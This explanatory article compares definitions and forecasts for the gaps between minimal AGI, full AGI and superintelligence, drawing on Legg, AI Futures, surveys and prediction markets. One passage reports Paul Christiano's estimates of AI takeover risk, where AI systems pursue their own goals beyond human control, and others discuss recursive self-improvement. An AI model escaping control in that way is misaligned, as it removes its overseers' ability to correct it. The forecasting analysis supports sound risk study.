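# How long from minimal AGI to full AGI, and from full AGI to superintelligence

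## The stages and what counts as the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of mental work people do, rather than one speciality such as Go. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that goes far beyond people across that whole range. Most AI forecasting concerns when AGI will arrive. A separate question is how long AI will then take to get from ordinary human ability to that of the best humans, and from there to superintelligence. Forecasters call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". Some expect it to last months, others decades.

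Part of that disagreement is about words. Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, proposed the term AGI in the early 2000s as the name of a field of study, and nobody fixed a definition at the time. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he recalled asking people why their dates differ so much from his. Often they were using the word differently, and sometimes he agreed with them about what would happen.

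### Legg's three stages

Legg defines minimal AGI, his lowest bar, as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. Such an AI no longer fails at tasks where we would be surprised to see a person fail. With a lower bar, an AI could qualify without abilities we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we think of people as generally intelligent.

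Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. The AI first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team gets a month or two, with full access to the AI's internals, to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If the team finds none, Legg would say that minimal AGI is here for most practical purposes.

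In December 2025, Legg described AI systems as not very good at counting the lines that meet at one point of a network diagram, which almost anyone can do. He said they were also not very good at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. An AI with either weakness falls short of minimal AGI, however good it is at mathematics.

Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including the rarest achievements. It must be able to invent the successor to quantum theory, for example, because a few people in history have done comparable things, but minimal AGI need not, because the typical person never could. Legg distinguishes the two stages because people could build an AI that reproduces typical thinking without knowing everything needed to reproduce extraordinary thinking. He gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

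The stage after full AGI is superintelligence, and Legg admits he is stuck on how to define it. Every definition he has tried had some significant problem. He describes it only vaguely, as a system with the generality of an AGI that is somehow far beyond what humans can reach, and he names no task that would mark the boundary.

### Superintelligence as a match for a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is close to Legg's minimal AGI. The report requires ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work, or about 5,000 full careers, in roughly one year. So a task that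 separates full AGI from superintelligence might be to produce, in about a year, everything a large branch of physics would find in a decade.

The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and so raise the standard an AI must beat. Without this limit, a human team could, in the extreme case, meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which an AI counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They set it aside, partly because humans who use AI could keep making it harder to meet for a long time.

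They treat all these labels as rough marks on a continuum. Behind the continuum is a formal measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which scores an agent π by its performance across all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments get more weight. The score has no special threshold at the human level. It also can't be computed exactly, so it can't be used to date a stage. It does show that the stages are conventions, and that the time between two of them partly depends on how someone chose to define them. Genewein and colleagues place expert-level AI somewhere between their AGI and their ASI but don't divide that range further, so their scheme has no name for Legg's full AGI.

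### Milestones defined by AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI. Its model tracks which parts of an AI company's research can be automated. AI Futures (2025) defines four relevant milestones.

An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the company's entire coding staff. On its own, it gets as much done as the human coders would without AI, so beyond this point the company would rather lose its human coders than the AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do that and also matches the research taste of the company's best researcher, which makes all the human researchers obsolete. Research taste means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

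Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. A more concrete working definition is AI that could fully automate 95% of the jobs Americans do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This definition is somewhat easier to meet because few of those jobs involve developing new physics.

AI Futures defines ASI as an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, measured in standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best person at some task is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI would have to be about 14 above it. No human population would ever contain someone at that level, so nobody could observe directly whether an AI was at 14 or at 10.

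| Milestone | What the AI must match or beat | Rough place on Legg's scale |
|---|---|---|
| AC | An AI company's whole coding staff | Not on the scale, since it covers one skill; could precede minimal AGI |
| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | The median human on most cognitive tasks | Minimal AGI, or slightly below it, since Legg allows no failures |
| SAR | The best human AI researchers | Best-human level in one profession; could precede full AGI or even minimal AGI |
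| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About full AGI |
| ASI, in AI Futures | The best individual, by a wide margin | Superintelligence, near the lower end |
| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | Well into superintelligence |

### How the endpoint changes the interval

An AI that beats the best individual at everything will normally arrive before one that beats an entire research field, because the field includes that individual and everyone else working in it. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events could therefore report different gaps between AGI and superintelligence if one defines superintelligence as beating the best individual and the other as beating the whole field.

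The gap between matching the best individual and matching a whole field depends on how well intellectual work divides. Because software can be copied, a company with one AI as good as a top expert could, given enough chips, run 200,000 copies for a year and get the 200,000 expert-years in the example above. If research splits neatly into parallel pieces, going from "best individual" to "whole field" is mostly a matter of hardware and might take little time. If discoveries have to come one after another, or if identical copies all miss the same things, extra copies help much less and the field-sized bar could stay out of reach for years. A huge, well-organised population of expert-level AIs might also outproduce a research field before any one of them was "twice as far above" the best human in the sense AI Futures uses.

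It is just as unclear whether the machine side of the comparison should be one model or a group of them. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may come as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Comparing such a society with a single person gives an earlier date for AGI than comparing one model with one person.

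Writers also use the labels differently. The podcaster Patel (2026) subtitled his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* "Why I now expect ...", but the endpoint he describes is AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is full AGI on Legg's scale, so comparing Patel's date with a forecast for the field-sized ASI could suggest a disagreement that may not exist. Usage varies even inside Google DeepMind. The company defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview Legg gave to the *Financial Times*. That sounds closer to full AGI than to the median human in *From AGI to ASI*.

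### Uneven ability

AI doesn't improve at everything together, which complicates defining the stages and the gaps between them. In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg pointed out that AI systems already spoke about 150 languages, which no person can do, but had trouble telling which of two cars in a picture was actually bigger.

The pattern persisted in the stronger systems of 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man named a definition or a test, and collected Astra's results. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These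 percentages don't share a scale, and a low one doesn't prove that Astra is worse than typical people unless we know how they would score. Scores can also depend heavily on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

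Legg rejected the claims. He thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work, 凤凰网 reported. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the directors of the company's new think tank, including Legg, say AGI is close but the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. Consistency is roughly what minimal AGI requires, and creativity is a large part of what full AGI adds.

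But AI systems have already shown a kind of creativity in some areas. By September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That achievement is exceptional by human standards, the kind Legg reserves for full AGI, yet it came when he thought minimal AGI had not arrived.

Because AI's abilities improve unevenly, the average speed of progress may be a poor guide to the length of the gap. Minimal AGI arrives when AI masters the last of the ordinary tasks, and full AGI arrives when it reaches the best human level at the last task of any kind, so the gap depends on when AI masters those two last tasks. Suppose that AI passes the best mathematicians in 2026 but can't learn a new job properly until 2030, and that the fix for learning carries it straight to expert level in everything that was still missing.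 Minimal and full AGI would then arrive together, and the gap would be zero. If instead one expert skill, perhaps judging which scientific questions are worth a career, took another decade, the gap would be ten years, even though AI had matched the best people at nearly everything else long before.

Under Legg's definitions, full AGI can't come before minimal AGI, because matching the best people at every task includes matching ordinary people at every task. Narrower milestones, such as a superhuman AI researcher, could come before or after minimal AGI. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers first and the best experts in every field later, and he thinks automating AI research will quickly lead to the second stage. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher might already be at work when minimal AGI arrives, and full AGI could follow soon after. If minimal AGI comes first, with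 only ordinary research ability, human researchers would still have to supply much of the insight for the next step.

The stages can even come out of order, because some definitions tolerate exceptions and others don't. A TED-AI has to outdo top experts in 95% of remote jobs, while a minimal AGI can't fail at even one ordinary task. Taken literally, these definitions mean that an AI that can't read a certain kind of diagram could be a TED-AI but not a minimal AGI. Probably few people would care by then. Legg expects the arguments over the word "AGI" to fade once systems are so capable that their generality seems obvious.

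### Existing in a laboratory and being in wide use

A stage also has more than one possible arrival date. The OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, the model the company was selling, so the laboratory was already ahead of what the public could test. After a release, it takes more time for prices to fall and for people to reorganise their work. A forecast for the first laboratory system and a forecast for a changed economy can therefore be years apart without contradicting each other.

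Cost is the easiest part of this delay to quantify. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices customers pay for a given level of performance have been falling faster, between 5-fold and 13-fold a year in the estimates they cite. An ability so expensive that only one company can use it once could become ordinary within a decade. They caution that in contests such as cyber-defence, an older model may be worth little, however cheap, if the other side has the latest one.

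The AI Futures milestones are defined by what AI can do in the laboratory within a limit on computing power. An Automated Coder may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, and a TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of the remote jobs at one time on half of the AI computing power in the United States. Neither definition requires anyone to have handed those jobs over to AI. Minimal AGI is also a laboratory milestone, and Legg doesn't think it would necessarily revolutionise the world, because it would match a typical person rather than an Einstein. He also expects trades such as plumbing to resist automation for a good while, since a robot plumber first has to work and then has to be cheaper than a human one.

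### Effective compute and recursive self-improvement

Many estimates of the intervals use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A better algorithm needs fewer calculations to reach the same performance, so it has the same effect as adding chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Each factor is uncertain, and a more recent estimate of 6 for algorithms would double the total. If the step from one stage to the next took a thousand times more effective compute, growth at tenfold a year would cover it in three years. The thousandfold figure is only an assumption, because the relationship between effective compute and ability is uncertain. Genewein and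 colleagues say that ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, or anything in between, and the length of the wait depends heavily on which is true.

Growth at a steady tenfold a year also assumes that AI doesn't change the speed of its own development. It could do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then improves that research further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how long each doubling of ability takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the previous one, any number of doublings fits within 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, and in theory ability becomes infinite by then. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the previous one, the tenth alone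 takes more than five years. Real systems reach limits well before infinity, so Genewein and colleagues expect growth in the fast case to follow an S-shaped curve, though nobody yet knows at what level of ability it would start to slow. The loop requires only skill at AI research, so it could be well under way before minimal AGI arrives.

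## Forecasts by individuals, surveys and prediction platforms

Unlike most forecasters, Legg gives a figure for one of the intervals. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In the Google DeepMind interview of December 2025, he agreed that full AGI would come within a decade. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, up from even odds "by 2028". The earlier forecast may have included 2028 itself, so his estimate may have risen by more than fifteen points. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and the gap is still three to six years, full AGI will follow between late 2030 and late 2033.

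### The origin of Legg's dates

Accounts date Legg's 2028 forecast to 2001, 2009 or 2011, and all three dates have some basis. Legg told Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed the underlying belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his blog post of 7 December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. That was still the year he thought most likely, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average of all possible years, was 2028. In 2011 he gave 2028 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and he has stated the forecast that way since.

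A forecast's mean and its 50% date differ when it has a long tail of late outcomes, as Legg's did. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal curve with its mean at 2028 and its peak at 2025. Measured from 2012, such a curve reaches 50% in about 2027, only a year before the mean, so it's fair to call his central date stable. His view of late outcomes changed more. In 2009 his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036, but in 2011 he thought the chance would not reach 90% until 2050.

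Legg's reasons concern when AGI will arrive. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. As they grow, algorithms that can use them become more valuable, and better algorithms in turn make additional chips and data more valuable. Legg also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would start happening then.

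In the 2009 post, Legg also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and concluded that the main problem left was to find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by neuroscience, because the brain seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that computer scientists already understood. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years. Large neural networks have arguably done so.

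In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to the narrow range. He doubted that equally clever and well-informed people would all give similar dates, so anyone who was 90% sure of 2018 to 2036 had to explain why the others were wrong. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed strongly. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that the sample was quite likely biased.

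Seventeen years later, Legg's central date looks much better than most opinion of the period. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, four fifths of poll respondents said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it (results reproduced in Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). But Legg's success so far concerns one date, and his reasoning for it doesn't indicate how long the step from typical to exceptional thinking should take.

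### Legg's reasons for a gap

Legg expects a gap because exceptional thinking may need an extra ingredient. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he suggested that this ingredient could be search, because he thought real creativity requires looking through many possibilities for the rare good one. His example was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had rated the move as unlikely based on human play, but its search showed that the move was very good. Legg said that language models at the time mostly blended their training data.

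If the missing capability was search, some of it has come early, since by 2026 AI was proving theorems that no person had proved. That suggests the short end of Legg's range of three to six years, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about fields such as literature or scientific strategy, where nobody can check a result quickly. Legg gave no calculation for the range, so it's best to treat it as the judgement of someone who knows the research well.

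He has never been as specific about the step to superintelligence. He argues from physics that it will come. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its cells fire perhaps 100 or 200 times a second, and its signals travel at about 30 metres a second. A data centre can draw 200 megawatts, its circuits can switch 10 billion times a second, and its signals can move at the speed of light. Each of these figures is between ten million and a hundred million times the brain's. So AI has a lot of room to improve beyond the human level, but the comparison can't be used to estimate how fast it will do so.

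In 2011 Legg thought that the engineers who understood a human-level AI would probably scale it up well beyond human level before it began improving itself. He said the self-improvement could be very fast, or impossible if extra computing power brought sharply diminishing returns. In the 2025 interview he still listed "quickly, slowly, never" as open possibilities.

### Dates from inside and around the AI companies

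According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said around the start of August 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, or between about August 2028 and August 2029. In January 2025 he had said three to five years, which covers 2028 to 2030, so his range has narrowed but still starts in 2028. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which an AI would pass if it knew only the physics of 1911 and arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Few people could pass that test, so Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. He therefore expects it roughly one to five years before Legg does, although the two men founded the company together and presumably see the same internal results.

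Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also forecasts only one milestone, "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, which means 2027 or the start of 2028. Without an earlier milestone, his forecast can't be used to measure a gap.

In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030 and four thousand is late 2035, so the phrase covers a wide range of dates. He has also suggested that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This claim is about total capacity, so billions of copies of a fairly ordinary AI could make it true without any of them being superintelligent.

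In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the job of an AI researcher. He expected superintelligence one or two years later, once many copies of that AI were working on AI research. His gap is so short partly because it starts from an AI well above minimal AGI at AI research, the skill that matters most for his argument.

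The most urgent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

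Christiano didn't state a gap, but if Legg is right that minimal AGI had not arrived by November 2026, Christiano's forecast implies a one-in-three chance, on the current course, that AI goes from below minimal AGI to superintelligence in under a year. Legg's estimate of three to six years from minimal to full AGI would rule that out. They can both be right only if the superintelligence still has some odd weakness that makes it fail Legg's test, which Christiano's phrase "almost everything" allows.

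Christiano's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are easy to confuse with this one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports an estimate from the same period, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covers the Toronto lectures where he spoke of a high risk within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and call the shots, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. That requires people to build very capable AI and then lose control of it, so a 10% risk of takeover in a year is consistent with a higher chance of superintelligence. Christiano puts the takeover risk well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

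### Interests and track records

Legg, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all helped found companies that sell AI. Predicting that AGI is near helps such a company raise money, hire people and make its products sound important. It can also hurt the company, because telling the public that superintelligence is close invites regulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

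Still, we can't infer how much someone has exaggerated from their motive to do so, and the company leaders' recent record is better than that of most of their critics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress too.

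If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, his AGI would take two to nine years. Nobody knows whether the correction holds over such long periods, and it applies to the time from now until an event rather than the time between two milestones. No one can yet score a forecast of the gap because, by Legg's definitions, neither milestone has been reached. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

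### What the sceptics dispute

The sceptics mostly argue about when AGI will arrive or what it will be able to do, and say less about the gap. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcaster Wiblin in 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038, by which he meant AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, but thought that less likely. Ord also argued that a system could become extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre and still lack abilities it would need to transform the economy immediately. On that view, how soon superintelligence follows AGI could depend heavily on the measure used.

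Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put AGI at least a decade away and probably much more. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031. A central difference between them is how much they think benchmark results reflect progress towards human-level AI, so they could still disagree about how far AI had to go even if it passed every existing test.

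After the release of Astra, some veterans of AGI research doubted that it qualified as AGI. Ben Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that the model only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than people do. But Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point", and he and other pioneers of the field always expected machines to pass it. So someone can doubt that AGI is close without expecting a long pause after it arrives.

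Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language made an unlimited range of tasks possible. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. By their definition, the gap between AGI and superintelligence has already lasted more than three years, and Legg's forecast of three to six years would refer to a different interval.

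### Surveys that asked about the interval

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of researchers how soon superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then gave the probability of "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years of HLMI and within 30 years.

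The question's starting point is close to minimal AGI but easier to reach, because it covers only most professions. Its endpoint resembles a superintelligence that beats the best individual, so the question spans both intervals on Legg's scale. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years | Years until 50%, at a steady yearly chance |
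|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 23 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 9 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 26 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the 30-year answers, assuming that the chance of superintelligence is the same in every year after HLMI. A 75% chance within 30 years then means about 4.5% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 15 years. The same assumption gives 9% within two years, close to the actual median of 10%, and it works almost as well for every group except the philosophers. The typical respondent therefore answered as if the yearly chance stayed about constant. Someone who expected AI to improve itself rapidly would have put much more of the probability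 into the first two years. A minority did, and the average for two years was 19%, nearly double the median.

The overall 75% is higher than the figure for three of the four groups because the AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that the enthusiasts and the philosophers attended, which probably helped the response rates. The most-cited authors gave a gap twice as long as the overall one, but most of them ignored the survey, so their figure comes from 29 people.

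AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, later asked a similar question. It defined HLMI much more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would be vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The median estimates were 10% and 50% in 2016, with 352 respondents, and 10% and 60% in 2022, with 738.

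That is surprisingly close to what Müller and Bostrom found. A machine that already beats human workers at every task has made most of the progress their survey asked about, so it should need less time for the rest. Perhaps the respondents expected the last part to be the slowest. I think it's more likely that many didn't think hard about the definitions and gave a low probability for two years and a middling one for 30. Respondents to both surveys also answered before AI agents could do long pieces of research work, so the results are better evidence of what researchers used to think than of how long the gap will be.

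### Recent panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest current effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the spring 2026 round, which asked participants when AGI would arrive. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP defined AGI as outperforming a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, and the median date was 2050. That definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, and the date is about 17 to 20 years later than Legg's forecast implies.

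There is some reason to think the panel expects progress to be too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced its proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes, less than a year after the paper came out. The paper also found that the experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

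The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its LEAP panel questions that bear on the speed of takeoff. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions about whether AI will accelerate AI research. Another question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that respondents had to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, so their answers are not simply probabilities of the scenarios. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they thought "rapid" had no chance of being the most common choice. The institute had first reported the answers as probabilities, and it agreed to correct part of the description.

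Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to forecast accurately, has two questions about AGI with very different criteria. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a reading test and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the stronger definition, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions across many subjects, write difficult programs, and assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands.

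Around the start of 2026, forecasters' median date for the weak version was late 2027. For the strong version, they gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The gap of roughly five years between the medians is within Legg's range of three to six, but it may not support his estimate, because the strong version doesn't require exceptional thinking and some of the gap may reflect the time needed to develop a robot that can build the car.

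Sarma and colleagues note that the platforms' forecasts have also moved, from about 50 years away to about five. In May 2026 an aggregate of Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi had a median of 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. That 16-year range is several times as long as the gap Legg expects.

Some prominent forecasts have no criteria. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that he didn't define it. Benaich scores his predictions every year, but it's hard to see how he could score this one without a definition. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

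### How the question changes the answer

A survey can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI will reach 50%, or for the chance that AGI will exist in, say, 20 years. Respondents give inconsistent answers to the two questions, which someone with a settled opinion would not do. AI Futures cites the huge differences in a 2023 survey as a reason not to rely on expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years for the same milestone. That is larger than most proposed gaps between AGI and superintelligence, though it would hardly matter if AGI were a century away.

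The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains an even larger discrepancy. The median date was 2047 for HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time, yet subtracting the dates implies that machines able to do every task would need another 69 years to be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the time it takes to put AI to work, but both questions were about feasibility. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

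### Why subtracting two medians can go wrong

Even when the questions are perfectly clear and the answers consistent, the difference between the median dates for two milestones may not equal the median estimate of the gap between them. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. In the first, everything goes well. In the second, AI soon matches ordinary people, but creativity proves hard. In the third, ordinary reliability proves hard, but the rest follows quickly once researchers achieve it.

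| Future | Minimal AGI | Full AGI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Creativity is hard | 2029 | 2037 | 8 |
| Reliability is hard | 2037 | 2039 | 2 |
| Median of the column | 2029 | 2037 | 2 |

The median dates are eight years apart, but the median gap is two years. The forecaster thinks a gap of two years or less is twice as likely as a longer one, which the two dates don't show. With other numbers, the difference between the median dates can make the gap look too short.

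Averages don't have this problem. Here the average dates are 2031 and about 2034.7, a difference of about 3.7 years, and the average gap is also about 3.7 years. But a few extreme answers can change an average a lot, and an average can't include answers of "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 but the average was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

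Subtracting a group's median dates can even hide disagreement about which milestone comes first. At a conference on AGI in 2009, researchers asked 21 attendees when AI would reach several milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality research, which suggests a gap of five years. Yet AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports little agreement about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the others, so some attendees probably expected Nobel-quality research before AI could pass a Turing test.

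It's better to ask forecasters for the gap itself, as Müller and Bostrom did and as Legg's interviewer in effect did. But adding a typical gap to the median date for one milestone can also give the wrong median date for the next. In the example, the median date for minimal AGI plus the median gap gives 2031, six years before the median date for full AGI. So Legg's even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, don't imply even odds of full AGI by 2034.

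## How long AI has taken to pass from ordinary to best human performance in single fields

No AI has yet gone from minimal to full AGI, but in several single fields AI has gone from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. The time this took is some evidence about the general case. It took nearly half a century in chess, but less than four years in mathematics and competitive programming.

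### Games

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the time chess programs took to go from beginner level to above the best human at 49 years. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should score about 64%. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. In 1957 the Bernstein program, the first that could play complete games, had a rating of around 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

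The starting date is poorly supported because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. The intermediate dates depend on which computers are counted. Belle, a special-purpose machine at Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983. But according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading home computer had a rating of 1631 in 1984, a little above the average player, and home computers passed the best humans in 2005. So even the step from average to best human play took home computers at least 21 years.

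Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they reached the human limit. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558. That program would have scored about 98% against the 2006 version of Rybka.

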